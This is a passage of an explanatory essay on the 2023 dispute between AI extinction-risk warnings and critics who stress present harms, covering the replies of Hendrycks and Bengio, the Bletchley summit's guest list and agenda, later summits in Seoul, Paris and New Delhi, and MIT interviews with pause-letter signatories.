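The most common criticism concerned who gained from the warnings. Dylan Baker, an engineer at DAIR, told Popular Science in *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* that the statement was "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff compared the signatories to people shouting "hold me back!" and called it a form of bluffing, though he also told the magazine that most of them meant well. In late June, the editors of the journal Nature wrote in an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" that talk of AI destroying humanity "plays into the tech companies' agenda", a passage quoted in *Attention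 on Existential Risk from AI Likely Hasn’t Distracted from Current Harms from AI*.

Rumman Chowdhury, who led Twitter's ethics team until Musk bought the company, told Rolling Stone that AI's builders say they will make something capable of killing everyone, and then say that only they have the skill to deal with it. That claim would be very useful to a company that wanted to help write its own rules. Her charge is more specific than an accusation of hype, but it fits the heads of AI companies much better than the academics who signed alongside them.

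Nearly all of these critics also made the distraction claim, though none of them measured the distraction. Baker said the discussion drew the public and regulators away from "the concrete harms of AI today", such as exploited labour and stolen data. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* (2023) noted that the statement, despite being one sentence long, repeated the most criticised feature of the pause letter, its focus on long-term risks. Nature's editors thought such talk hindered effective regulation. Two weeks before the statement, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, had made the same argument in response to Hinton. In the institute's *No need to wait for the future*, they wrote that a focus on imagined risks "does a disservice to the people and the planet" that AI affects now. They gave the example of data centres,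 saying a medium-sized one may use 360,000 gallons of water a day for cooling.

Joy Buolamwini focused on people already exposed to harm. As a student, she had found that face-detection software often missed her dark-skinned face but detected a white Halloween mask. She and Gebru later tested commercial systems that classify faces by sex and found error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women, against 0.8% for white men. "People's lives are at stake, but not because of some super intelligent system," she told Rolling Stone, blaming overreliance on technical systems instead. The Center for Humane Technology's *Why AI Bias Is Existential with Dr. Joy Buolamwini* uses "existential" in Whittaker's sense. At a closed-door meeting on AI that summer, Buolamwini told President Biden about Robert Williams, a Black man whom Detroit police had wrongly arrested.

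Chowdhury found it unsurprising that people who fear extinction tend to share a race, sex and income level, because people who rarely suffer from structural inequality will look elsewhere for the world's biggest problems. This could well explain why some people notice one danger before another, but it isn't evidence of how big either danger is.

Mhairi Aitken, an ethics fellow at the Alan Turing Institute, told The Times that superintelligent AI was a familiar Hollywood plot, which made it compelling, but that it was "nonetheless false" (The Herald). Her objection is separate from the privilege critique because it doesn't depend on how privileged the signatories were. The plot's familiarity is a reason to check whether people believe it too easily, but it doesn't show that the threat is fictional, since films also depicted pandemics before 2020. Hinton had told NPR that May, "This isn't just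 a science fiction problem." His interviewer, Allyn (2023), took him to mean threats such as disinformation campaigns that interfere with elections more than a robot invasion, so part of his warning was about something the critics also feared.

Rolling Stone asked how the risk of extinction would have changed if people had listened to Gebru. The risk might well have fallen. "Stochastic Parrots" questioned the race to build ever larger models, and if Google and its rivals had slowed down in 2021 for her reasons, safety researchers would have gained the time that FLI asked for two years later.

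### The replies

In response, Dan Hendrycks, the Center for AI Safety's director, told O'Brien that there was no reason societies couldn't handle the "urgent, ongoing harms" of current products while also starting on "potential catastrophes around the corner". He said nobody was claiming that GPT-4 could cause an extinction, and compared the signatories to the nuclear scientists of the 1930s, who urged caution before anyone had built a bomb. He told Popular Science that it would be reckless to prioritise only present harms, and also reckless to ignore them.

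This answers people who think the two concerns are incompatible, as FLI's reply to the Stochastic Parrots authors did. But Baker and Nature's editors were worried about how regulators would divide their time.

The center then went further than saying so. In June 2023 it published a one-page document, the Center for AI Safety's *Existing Policy Proposals Targeting Present and Future Harms*, backing three proposals that other people had designed for current systems:

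- **Legal liability.** Developers of general-purpose AI should not be able to escape responsibility for harm with a standard disclaimer. The center thought this would help people harmed by bias or misinformation, and would also make companies treat safety as a priority from the start.
- **Scrutiny throughout development.** Regulators should examine training data and design choices as well as finished applications. This could reduce bias and stop companies from profiting from copyrighted work without paying for it. The center also hoped it would slow research into more capable systems.
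- **Human oversight.** A person should be able to override an automated decision in high-risk uses, as the draft EU AI Act required. The same arrangement might allow someone to catch and disable a hazardous system.

The center took the first two from a policy brief by the AI Now Institute, which Whittaker and Kate Crawford had founded. So within weeks of the extinction statement, its organisers were publicly recommending policies from Whittaker's side of the dispute. The document is short, and endorsing a policy takes little effort compared with lobbying for it. But the endorsement is hard to reconcile with the idea that the center wanted regulators to ignore existing products, since liability and data rules would bind OpenAI and Google immediately.

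Yoshua Bengio replied at greater length in the FAQ, accepting much of what the critics said about power. He wrote that a "small non-representative group" controlled the expertise and capital behind AI, possibly at the expense of many others, and that this group was mostly white men with computer science degrees from the richest countries. He recommended Ruha Benjamin's *Race after Technology*. He wanted one regulatory framework for all the harms, centered on human rights.

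Bengio answered the distraction claim with a comparison to climate change. He suggested that the droughts it is causing today are no reason to ignore the higher seas it will bring later. Droughts and rising seas have a common cause, so cutting emissions helps with both. Audits, oversight and tests for potential harm, which Bengio listed, similarly help with both present and future AI risks. But he also wanted to restrict access to the most powerful general systems, and the analogy doesn't extend to that policy. Makers of these systems would no longer share the code, and ideally neutral international organisations would control the systems. Someone whose main fear is that a handful of companies already control AI might find that policy worse than the problem, at least if the international organisations never appeared.

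Bengio also argued that, contrary to what the critics said, media attention to existential risk was speeding up political discussion of regulation and helping efforts to address present harms "more than any other previous attempt". He cited recent declarations by Biden and Sunak, but two politicians' declarations are weak evidence for this claim.

Bengio was least convincing on who gains from the warning. He asked himself whether talk of superhuman AI was just hype serving "a clique of AI experts and a small group of companies". He replied that he wasn't certain superhuman AI was near, that there was a significant chance of it within a decade, and that over 100 professors had signed the extinction statement. These are reasons to think the warning is sincere and might be true, but they don't show that companies won't profit from it. He did add that preventive policies should not magnify "an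 already unfair concentration of power".

By October, Hinton had endorsed a similar position. *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, which he wrote with Bengio and others, describes misinformation and algorithmic discrimination as already evident and calls it vital to address both ongoing and emerging harms. "This is not a question of either/or," they wrote. This was quite different from his answer to Tapper, although he had not withdrawn the ranking.

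In *Nature and the Machines*, Price and Connelly (2023), two Cambridge-linked scholars of existential risk, objected most to the Nature editors' line that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". They argued that the worse a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. They suggested the rate of serious accidents on commercial flights, roughly one in ten million, as a very crude upper limit for a risk to the whole species. In their view, Nature's editors could not have shown that the risk from AI was that low, because no adequate scientific discussion had shown it.

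This is a strong reply to a journal that wanted people to stop discussing the subject. Price and Connelly's main example is more awkward for them, because Whittaker could have used it too. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, engineers at the company that supplied its booster seals warned that the seals might fail in the cold, and managers overruled them. Price and Connelly conclude that institutions should listen to experts who bring bad news. But Google employed Gebru as an expert to examine the harms of its systems, and her managers told her to withdraw her findings.

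### What to act on first

Extinction would kill everyone AI systems now harm. Mellow and Woodruff would die along with Hinton, and they would have had less out of life. So if there is any real chance of extinction, it is a mistake to treat it as a rich person's problem, though that doesn't mean governments should deal with it first.

In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, published the day the statement appeared, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) made the best case for putting present risks first. They argued that if existing systems or their immediate successors might wipe us out, the industry leaders who signed should shut down their data centres at once and hand everything over to governments. But if the danger depends on a scientific advance nobody can predict, they said, then risks that are already here are more urgent, and we know how to reduce some of them.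 They also thought a person using AI recklessly or maliciously was a more likely and earlier danger than a rogue system. They criticised who was speaking and who stood to gain, calling the signatories an "AI power list" and warning against people who want to "profit from bringing the people fire, and be trusted as the firefighters".

The dilemma leaves out a danger that is years away but takes years to prepare for. Bengio was 95% confident that superhuman AI would arrive in 5 to 20 years, and he thought societies and governments adapt slowly. On those assumptions, it made sense to start preparing in 2023, and people could consistently warn of the danger without shutting down the data centres immediately.

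He also suggested a way to estimate the risk. The reader assigns a probability to each of four statements: (A) within ten years we will know how to build a superhuman AI that a midsize company can afford; (B) given A, someone will deliberately give it a catastrophic goal; (C) given A, someone will make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, perhaps by accident; and (D) existing defences will protect us anyway. The risk is then approximately

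P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D)).

The middle term is the chance that at least one of B and C happens. As an illustration, someone who puts A at 50%, B and C at 20% each, and D at 90% would get 0.5 × 0.36 × 0.1, or 1.8%. A sceptic who agreed on everything else but put A at 5% would get 0.18%. Aitken and Whittaker would presumably put A near zero, so the other estimates would hardly matter.

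Even a fairly high probability of extinction isn't enough to decide what to do first. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, far more than anyone has attributed to biased software. But no amount of spending can remove the whole 1%, so the choice depends on how much a given sum would reduce it. If ten million dollars of safety research lowered the probability by one part in a billion, it would save eight lives in expectation, and the same money might do more good if spent on checking housing and benefits systems. If the research lowered the probability by one part in a million, it would save 8,000, and the answer would probably change. Neither side offered such figures in 2023. Lazar and his co-authors made a reasonable point that we should focus on "things we can study, understand and control", while Bengio could answer that extinction, unlike a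 bad housing algorithm, leaves nobody to correct the mistake.

Part of the critics' case doesn't depend on how present harms compare with extinction. A company that underpays data workers or sells police a faulty face-matching system is wronging someone, and it ought to stop however large the other dangers are. If this is right, present harms don't need to outrank extinction to deserve immediate action, and calling them "existential" may be unnecessary. The same reasoning doesn't justify telling other people to stop working on extinction risk.

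Lazar and colleagues asked why anyone should trust us to handle future AI if we won't do the hard work of handling the AI we have. The safety researchers Brauner and Chan argued from the other side, in the August 2023 TIME article *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, that fixing current problems could help prevent extinction. So the two sides wanted similar things on liability and audits. They disagreed most about who should have the power to carry out these measures. A week after the extinction statement, Whittaker told Context that meaningful regulation would come from demands by "the people who are most at risk of harm", and she put her hopes in privacy laws and labour organising.

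### Later statements

Whittaker has kept to her view that the main problem is concentrated corporate power. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, she warned of a "pretty profound threat" to privacy, citing Recall, a Microsoft feature that took a screenshot of the user's desktop every few seconds (The Irish Times' *Rapid growth of AI poses ‘profound’ threat to privacy* (2025)). A year later, in the AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026), she argued that even open-source AI does little to change who holds the data, computing power and infrastructure.

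She has also continued to use the word "existential" in her own way. In Fortune's *AI agents are an existential threat to secure messaging* (2025), the threat is to the existence of private communication. She was still criticizing what companies were already doing, which by then included building agents into their products. She called this a "very, very dangerous architectural decision".

Some critics have become harsher about motives. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, compares AI companies with tobacco companies. He argues that tobacco executives asked for more research into harms that scientists had already found, whereas AI executives talk about future harms to make current ones look small. He notes that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated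 the extinction statement in September 2023, praised the industry's voluntary rules moments later, and within months was pushing to weaken much of the AI Act. These events fit his theory, but they would also fit ordinary lobbying about costs and competition. He attributes the statement to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, who signed it but did not publish it. He doesn't claim to know of any plan, and thinks it more likely that executives saw how well the message worked and "pushed ahead".

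Bengio has taken the warning to the UN Security Council, where he called uncontrolled frontier AI an unprecedented threat, "far bigger than any personal, commercial, or national interest" (Bengio).

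## Who was invited to the Bletchley summit

On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened, more than 100 organisations and individuals called it "a missed opportunity" in an open letter to Rishi Sunak. Three British organisations coordinated the letter: the Trades Union Congress (TUC), a federation of 48 unions; Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI; and the Open Rights Group, which works on privacy and free expression online. Much of their complaint was about who would attend. The government published a guest list the next day, so this complaint is easier to check than claims about Hinton's or Musk's motives.

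### The open letter

In the text that the TUC released, the signatories made all four claims of the privilege critique. They complained that the summit had "marginalised" the workers and communities that AI affects most, and that the government had been selective about which civil society groups it involved. They also thought the event focused too much on the remote existential risks of systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules".

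The signatories gave examples of harm from everyday life. They described people being fired by an algorithm, lenders unfairly profiling applicants because of their identity or postcode, and governments using biometric surveillance and discredited predictive policing methods. They also described small businesses and artists losing out while a handful of technology companies gain power. They gave no figures or named cases, so the letter adds little to the evidence on how common these harms are.

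The signatories asked for a wide range of expertise and an "equal seat at the table" for the communities most exposed to harm, at the summit and in the work that followed. They did not ask Sunak to cancel the summit or drop frontier AI from it, and they argued that dealing with present harms would "lay the foundations for managing future risks". Their position was much milder than Bender's, and someone who feared extinction could have signed the letter.

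Cantwell-Corn's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* names Amnesty International, Liberty, Privacy International and the Open Data Institute among the signatories. Several large union federations signed too. One of them, the International Trade Union Confederation, represents 191 million workers in 167 countries and territories, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’*. Few of those workers probably had a view on the summit, but their federations bargain over hiring, monitoring and dismissal, decisions that employers were handing to software.

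Some of the organisers went further than the letter. Abby Burke of the Open Rights Group said the government had "excluded those who are experiencing harms" along with other critical experts and activists. Kate Bell of the TUC said it "shouldn't just be tech bros and politicians" who shape the future of AI. The charge that critics were excluded is more serious than the charge that they were marginalised, and it turned out to be harder to support.

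Each group knew whether it had been invited, but none could have known the total number of guests. Byline Times (2023) had complained on 23 October that the government would not tell the public who was coming.

### The official list

The UK government list, last updated on 31 October, has 120 guests. Academic and civil society bodies are the largest group, with 46 (38%), followed by 40 companies and related organisations (a third), 27 governments besides the host, and 7 multilateral organisations such as the OECD and UNESCO.

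The guest list included several of the government's critics: the AI Now Institute, Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Mozilla Foundation. AI Now and Mozilla had also signed the open letter criticising the guest list, though they were on it. The list therefore doesn't support the idea that only tech bros and politicians were there. By a rough count, seven of the 46 work largely on catastrophic risk or fund such work, among them the Center for AI Safety, the Future of Life Institute and the funder Open Philanthropy. About as many concentrate on present harms, so safety organisations did not crowd out the others.

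The figure of 46 overstates civil society's presence, because the government counted academia and civil society together. Seventeen of the 46 are universities or parts of universities, and Oxford appears three times. Others are hardly civil society groups. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency is a British government funding body, the Technology Innovation Institute belongs to Abu Dhabi's government, and Cohere for AI was the research arm of Cohere, an AI company listed separately among the businesses. Only six of the 46 are based outside Europe and North America.

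The list includes no trade union and no organisation of artists, consumers, benefit claimants or the data workers who label text and images for AI companies, so the letter was right on this point. Buolamwini's group campaigns for people whom facial recognition misidentifies, and an academic may study algorithmic management closely, but neither is accountable to warehouse workers as a union is.

American organisations were the largest group among the businesses. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* found that 20 of the 40 industry bodies had their headquarters in the United States, though most of the leading AI developers were also based there. It classed 34 of the 40 as technology companies, of which 18 were larger established firms and 16 were start-ups or scale-ups. The other six included trade bodies such as techUK.

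A count of organisations can also mislead because it includes OpenAI and University College Cork once each, though nobody would expect them to have equal influence. The list doesn't show how senior each guest was or how long they spoke. The count may still be a fair guide to the number of people who attended. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) puts attendance at approximately 150 representatives, so if every organisation on the list came, most can have sent only one person.

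### The organisers' reasons

Matt Clifford, one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit, said beforehand that Bletchley Park was small and that he wanted a focused discussion. He expected about 100 people, split roughly between ministers, chief executives, academics and civil society, and said this meant "very tough decisions about invitations" (UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’*). The only companies there would be those "building the most powerful models".

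Tech Monitor reported that he denied letting the technology giants "pull up the drawbridge". He argued that companies with potentially dangerous systems should face more scrutiny, while companies with narrower products should be free to innovate. On this view, an invitation was more an obligation to face scrutiny than a privilege. This is a sensible answer to the charge of regulatory capture, provided that someone at the meeting was able to scrutinise the companies.

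But the government didn't keep to Clifford's rule. Salesforce, Sony, Palantir, the cybersecurity firm Darktrace and the German defence start-up Helsing were all on the final list, and none of them was building the most powerful models in 2023. Attendance also grew from the planned 100 to about 150. Since there was room for Salesforce, lack of space can't be the whole explanation for leaving out the TUC.

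The more important reason was the subject. In its introduction to the summit, the UK government wrote that it would concentrate on two kinds of risk from frontier AI. One was misuse, such as a criminal or terrorist using a model to help with a biological or cyber attack, and the other was loss of control over advanced systems. The government said it did not mean to minimise misinformation, bias, discrimination or mass automation, but thought existing international processes and national policies were the best place to address them. Its examples of international processes included the OECD, the Council of Europe and the G7's Hiroshima process.

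There are good reasons to divide up the work. The Council of Europe was already negotiating a treaty on AI and human rights, and no comparable body was working on models that might help someone make a pathogen. A meeting on biological weapons needs biologists and security officials more than union officers. A summit that covered every AI issue might also have failed to reach any agreement.

But the defence is weaker than it looks, because none of the other places had just brought Kamala Harris, Ursula von der Leyen and the heads of the main AI companies together to talk about bias. In a speech on 26 October, Sunak said that Britain would not rush to regulate and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something "we don't yet fully understand" (Computer Weekly). The question is fair for a model nobody has built, but it is a poor reason to delay dealing with hiring software, which regulators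 could already inspect. He also said in the speech that people did not need to lose sleep over the existential risk, but that the consequences would be very serious if it came about.

The organisers also pointed to the events held before the summit. The UK government counted 24, which it ran with the Royal Society, the British Academy, techUK, the Alan Turing Institute and others, and said it had reached hundreds of people and organisations. Participants raised bias, deepfakes, jobs and the worries of the creative industries. Some warned of "regulatory capture", in which complicated rules could favour the technology giants over smaller firms. Officials had therefore heard many of the concerns in the open letter. But being heard at a workshop beforehand is less than having an equal seat, and the named partners again include an industry trade body but no union.

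Complaints may have affected the agenda. In September, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute worried that the government had narrowed the summit to frontier AI. By the end of October he thought its scope had widened a little. In PoliticsHome's *Key Players Remain Unconvinced About The Government's AI Safety Summit*, he said the original proposal was "very much about existential risk and biosecurity" but had since expanded to include misinformation that might damage democratic institutions.

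People who had little else in common with the TUC also felt shut out. Ekaterina Almasque, a partner at the venture capital firm OpenOcean, told Tech Monitor that it was risky to make decisions without prominent start-ups. Investors are not a marginalised community, but the government had left out nearly everyone who lacked either a very large model or a reputation in AI policy, and people harmed by AI were one of several groups excluded.

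### What the first day covered

According to the programme from the UK government, the first day began with four roundtables on risk:

1. misuse of frontier AI, including biological and cyber attacks;
2. unpredictable leaps in what the models can do;
3. loss of human control; and
4. the integration of frontier AI into society, including election disruption, bias, crime and global inequality.

Three of the four roundtables were about dangers from more capable models, and the fourth had to cover nearly everything the letter's signatories cared about. This supports their complaint about the balance, but it doesn't quite support the charge that the summit was about speculative existential risks, since only the third roundtable was mainly about those. Participants in the first thought GPT-4 and its equivalents already made some attacks slightly easier.

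The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) collects the session chairs' summaries of the conclusions. The group on loss of control was less alarmed than the critics might have expected. It concluded that current models posed no existential risk and that it was unclear whether anyone could ever build a system able to escape human oversight, though there was not enough evidence to rule it out. But it thought a pause in some aspects of frontier development might be suitable.

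The group on society used stronger language. In a document published by the British government, it concluded that known frontier systems were "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". Whittaker uses "existential" in the same sense. The group wanted governments to apply existing laws on privacy, liability and intellectual property, and to involve a wide cross-section of citizens in decisions about AI.

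Marietje Schaake of Stanford University, a former member of the European Parliament and a persistent critic of the technology companies, chaired the roundtable. None of that day's eight roundtable chairs worked for an AI company. Four were ministers or officials, and four came from universities, research bodies or civil society. The chairs had no control over what governments did afterwards, but they wrote up the meeting's conclusions.

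Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, attended the first day and gave his impressions in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*. He wrote that part of the answer to whether the right people were there was "obviously" no, because the subject was far too big for a hundred or so guests. But he found a wide range of expert views, and a better balance of men and women than at most technology events. Fear of extinction dominated some discussions and not others. Meta sent its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, and its head of global affairs, Nick Clegg, to argue for optimism. The companies therefore disagreed about extinction, which counts against the view that the whole industry wanted to promote the fear.

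Martin nevertheless shared one of the critics' worries. A decade or two earlier, he wrote, governments had sincerely but wrongly warned of a "Cyber Pearl Harbor", and had paid less attention to the ordinary software flaws that let criminals steal data every day. He feared the same could happen with AI. The comparison assumes that the larger threat from AI is also close to non-existent, but it comes from someone who used to run the relevant agency and who thought the summit was a good idea.

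### The second day and the attendees' dissent

The second day was much more exclusive. Sunak chaired two sessions, according to The National's *Rishi Sunak to lead talks at first AI Safety Summit* (2023). One was for a small group of governments and international bodies, and in the other, the leading AI companies and some academics and civil society representatives joined them. Amba Kak, the executive director of the AI Now Institute, was one of three civil society participants, according to the institute's *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing*.

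Kak (2023), in *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*, told the leaders and executives at the summit that she was one of "woefully few civil society voices in the room". She thought people with direct conflicts of interest should not be driving the conversation. Her main subject was the concentration of power. She argued that the pursuit of ever larger models increases demand for chips, cloud computing and data that only a few companies control, so governments that treat larger models as inevitable end up entrenching those companies. This is a more careful version of the claim about who gains, since it would hold even if every executive in the room were sincere.

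That session produced the summit's most concrete agreement, a plan for governments to help test new models before and after release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the participants as ten countries, the European Union and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. It lists no civil society organisation, although Kak and two others were there. It also omits China, which had signed the broader Bletchley Declaration the day before. A third of the organisations on the official guest list were from industry, but companies made up nearly half of the parties named in this agreement. The second day therefore supports the letter's charge better than the guest list does.

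The companies agreed to outside testing of their own products, which does not obviously benefit them. Kak welcomed the agreement but thought a voluntary promise would stay fragile until legislators wrote it into law, and she asked what would happen to systems already on sale. Some company involvement was probably unavoidable. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023) criticises the summit's limited inclusivity and the influence of American technology companies on its agenda, but calls the companies' engagement "a boon" because rules are unlikely to work without their support.

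Twelve attendees published a joint dissent at the end of the summit, and the AI Now Institute reproduced it in *AI Now joins civil society groups in statement calling for regulation*. Seven were organisations, including the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, and five were individuals, including Schaake. They wanted governments to enforce existing laws, require independent testing and give regulators the power to punish companies. They said companies should not be allowed to "mark their own homework". They also acknowledged that they were "a limited few" who could not speak for all the communities that AI affects.

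Scientific American's *AI Needs Rules, but Who Will Get to Make Them?* put their number at 11 organisations, one in ten of the participants, and reported them as claiming that the summit did the world a disservice by dwelling on future risks. Their own wording was more moderate. They wrote that frontier models may have motivated the summit, but that existing systems were already doing significant harm and that dealing with this was "critical groundwork" for later risks. One of the seven organisations, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, is a London think tank that works on extreme risks, and it evidently saw no conflict between fearing a catastrophe and wanting regulators to act on present harms.

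Some of the dissenters were blunter in interviews. Alexandra Reeve Givens, whose Center for Democracy & Technology had signed, told the magazine she had worried that a narrow focus on long-term safety "might distract" policymakers. Chinasa Okolo of the Brookings Institution, another signatory, said the main conversations had left out the harm AI does to data labellers. That omission was plausibly an effect of the guest list, which included no organisation of data labellers.

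The magazine cited the term "frontier AI" as a sign of company influence, because OpenAI, Google and others had recently named their joint body the Frontier Model Forum, which was also invited. The term is weaker evidence than the testing agreement or the absence of unions, because a government can borrow an industry's word without adopting its interests.

### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

Kak had told the leaders at Bletchley that she hoped to find herself in "a very different room" when they met again in South Korea and France. The next room was different mainly in being smaller. Britain and South Korea hosted the Seoul summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, partly online, and the participants are listed in the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024). This table compares the two official lists and counts the hosts among the governments:

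| | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Academia and civil society | 46 (38%) | 9 (18%) |
| Industry and related bodies | 40 (33%) | 18 (36%) |
| Governments | 28 (23%) | 20 (40%) |
| Multilateral organisations | 7 (6%) | 3 (6%) |
| Total | 121 | 50 |

Bletchley had slightly more academic and civil society bodies than companies, while Seoul had twice as many companies as such bodies, and neither included a union. AI Now, the Algorithmic Justice League, Mozilla, the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Center for AI Safety were at Bletchley but not at Seoul. The Ada Lovelace Institute and FLI were at both, and Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that Rumman Chowdhury co-founded, was new at Seoul.

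This may not have been deliberate. *The AI Seoul Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the event as a "mini summit" with the same invitation list as Bletchley but lower attendance. If so, some invited groups may have stayed away. But its account of the leaders' session mentions only governments and a select group of companies, which presented the safety measures they had taken.

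The official agenda had become broader. South Korea's president added "innovation" and "inclusivity" to safety, and ten countries and the EU promised in the Seoul Declaration to include a wide range of stakeholders in discussions of AI (Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 10 nations and EU recommit to safe inclusive AI*). The *Statement of Korean Civil Society on the 2024 AI Seoul Summit* (2024), published by Minbyun, an association of progressive lawyers, called it worthwhile to raise awareness of AI's risks and discuss how to protect people's rights. But the Korean civil society groups objected to doing so in "an elite club of a few developed countries" (quoted in Inquirer's *South Korea and Britain host AI summit with safety top of agenda*). Their complaint was more about poorer countries than about companies, and the attendance list supports it. Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria had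 been at Bletchley but were not at Seoul.

France invited a wider range of people to the Paris summit of February 2025, which had more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. One of its five themes was the future of work, a likely priority for the TUC. In the *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*, the organisers called the summit "unprecedented in its inclusiveness". They said they had consulted 800 companies and civil society organisations, and that more than 700 stakeholders had taken part in working groups.

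In DFRLab's *At the AI Action Summit, bragging rights for hosts* (2025), Konstantinos Komaitis wrote that civil society organisations found it extremely difficult to get a ticket. He reported that governments met behind closed doors on the second day and wrote the final communiqué without anyone else's input. In *AI Action Summit*, the Paraguayan digital rights group TEDIC noted a lack of civil society organisations, especially from Latin America. With a thousand guests, many more people could talk to one another, but they apparently had little more influence over the text.

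The declaration did reflect more of the critics' concerns. It called for "inclusive and sustainable" AI and included plans to study AI's effects on jobs and the environment. Sixty-one countries and regional blocs signed it, but the United States and Britain refused. Existential risk had almost disappeared from the official documents. FLI urged countries not to sign, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the summit a "missed opportunity". The TUC and its allies had used the same phrase about Bletchley, for nearly the opposite reason.

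The 2025 Paris summit suggests that present harms competed with investment as well as extinction risk for governments' attention, and that AI companies did well whichever of the two dominated. People who worked on present harms got some of the wording they wanted in Paris, but investment took most of the space. President Macron announced commitments of more than €109 billion for AI in France, and companies showed off new products. AlgorithmWatch's *AI Action Summit in Paris* lamented that the organisers had not used the chance to challenge the industry's belief that bigger is better. One summit can't settle the matter, because governments also had new reasons to talk about growth by 2025, including a new American administration hostile to regulation.

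The New Delhi summit of 2026 seems to have continued in the same direction. *Has Big Tech hijacked the AI summits?* estimates that about 150 academics attended, against "many hundreds" of people from industry. The seven-part agenda ranged from human capital and inclusion to economic growth. Prime Minister Narendra Modi held a separate roundtable with chief executives, but university researchers got nothing comparable. The article is an opinion piece by Nadesalingam, an associate professor who wants academics to have a larger role, and it doesn't count unions or campaign groups. Even if the numbers are rough, the contrast with Bletchley is striking. In 2023 the organisers had at least described the companies as the ones under scrutiny, whereas the 2026 summit reminded Nadesalingam of "a high-end trade fair".

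## What the letter's signatories said about their reasons

Some direct evidence of why people signed the pause letter comes from two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who wrote to early signatories in the spring of 2023 to ask their reasons.

### The MIT interviews

For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) sent 143 emails to the first hundred signatories whose addresses were public and to nearly every early signatory at MIT, where they hoped for a better response. They received 37 contributions, interviewing 21 people and collecting written answers from the others. The interviewees came from five continents and included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and chief executives. FLI had personally asked hundreds of such experts to sign before it published the letter, and their names gave it much of its credibility.

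Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and several doubted that a pause was the right request. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought FLI had asked for the wrong thing for the wrong reasons. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter.

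The students also found that a large majority of respondents did not "envision the apocalyptic scenario" in parts of the letter. That phrase comes from one anonymous respondent, and the students applied it to most of the others without giving a number. None of the ten statements they asked people to rate was about extinction, so the finding depends on how they interpreted the interviews and written answers.

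Most of these signatories wanted to draw attention to the subject more than they wanted a pause. Vardi valued the letter as the first public statement in which many technology leaders said AI was too important to leave to the free market. Baeza-Yates expected the famous signatories to make it influential. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol, was thinking of governments: "A thousand signatures won't make a difference. Regulators will." Peter Reiner, who works on neuroethics at the University of British Columbia, thought the letter made it somewhat easier for companies to justify being cautious.

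Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist at the University of the Witwatersrand in South Africa, said, "Obviously you don't agree with everything when you sign a document like this." Many people treat petitions this way, but readers don't see their reservations. A signature lends a letter authority even if the signatory disagrees with almost every line. The critics therefore had some excuse for assuming that the signatories meant what the letter said.

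### What worried them

Many of the signatories' worries would have fitted easily into the Stochastic Parrots authors' reply. Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training software through rewards), feared that propagandists would use language models to manipulate politics. Rosman expected criminals to clone people's voices for fake kidnapping calls, and thought democracies couldn't cope with the amount of misinformation that was coming.

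Most interviewees mentioned job losses. Rosman thought society could not realistically retrain everyone in time, and worried that mass unemployment could lead to violence. Alessandro Perilli, a former executive at the software company Red Hat, had represented one of the world's biggest automation projects, but said he had never before felt that technology put jobs at serious risk.

Reiner's main concern was that a very few companies were close to becoming more powerful than the largest nation states. He said that "we're just walking blindly into that situation". Winfield objected that huge companies were making money from science the public had paid for, without sharing the wealth.

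Some signatories also raised what the students call "AI colonialism", scholars' term for the idea that AI repeats colonial patterns through cheap labour and the spread of one culture's values. Winfield was angry that content moderators in poorer countries look at disturbing material for hours a day, without psychological support, for a tiny fraction of a typical Meta salary. Perilli didn't want the whole world to use an AI shaped after a "white and entitled Caucasian guy that works in the top university". Mitchell had made much the same complaint about whose values the companies meant when they promised to align AI with human values.

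But discrimination, one of the critics' main concerns, is almost absent. Struckman and Kupiec sort the worries under ten headings, including unhealthy attachment to chatbots and damage to the environment, which very few people mentioned, but none of the ten is discrimination. The only person they quote on harm from facial recognition is Yu-Ting Kuo, a former Microsoft vice-president who had not signed the letter. Kuo regretted that government agencies had used such technology against citizens. The students chose the headings, so they may have missed something. Still, the gap is what one would expect if Chowdhury is right about structural inequality.

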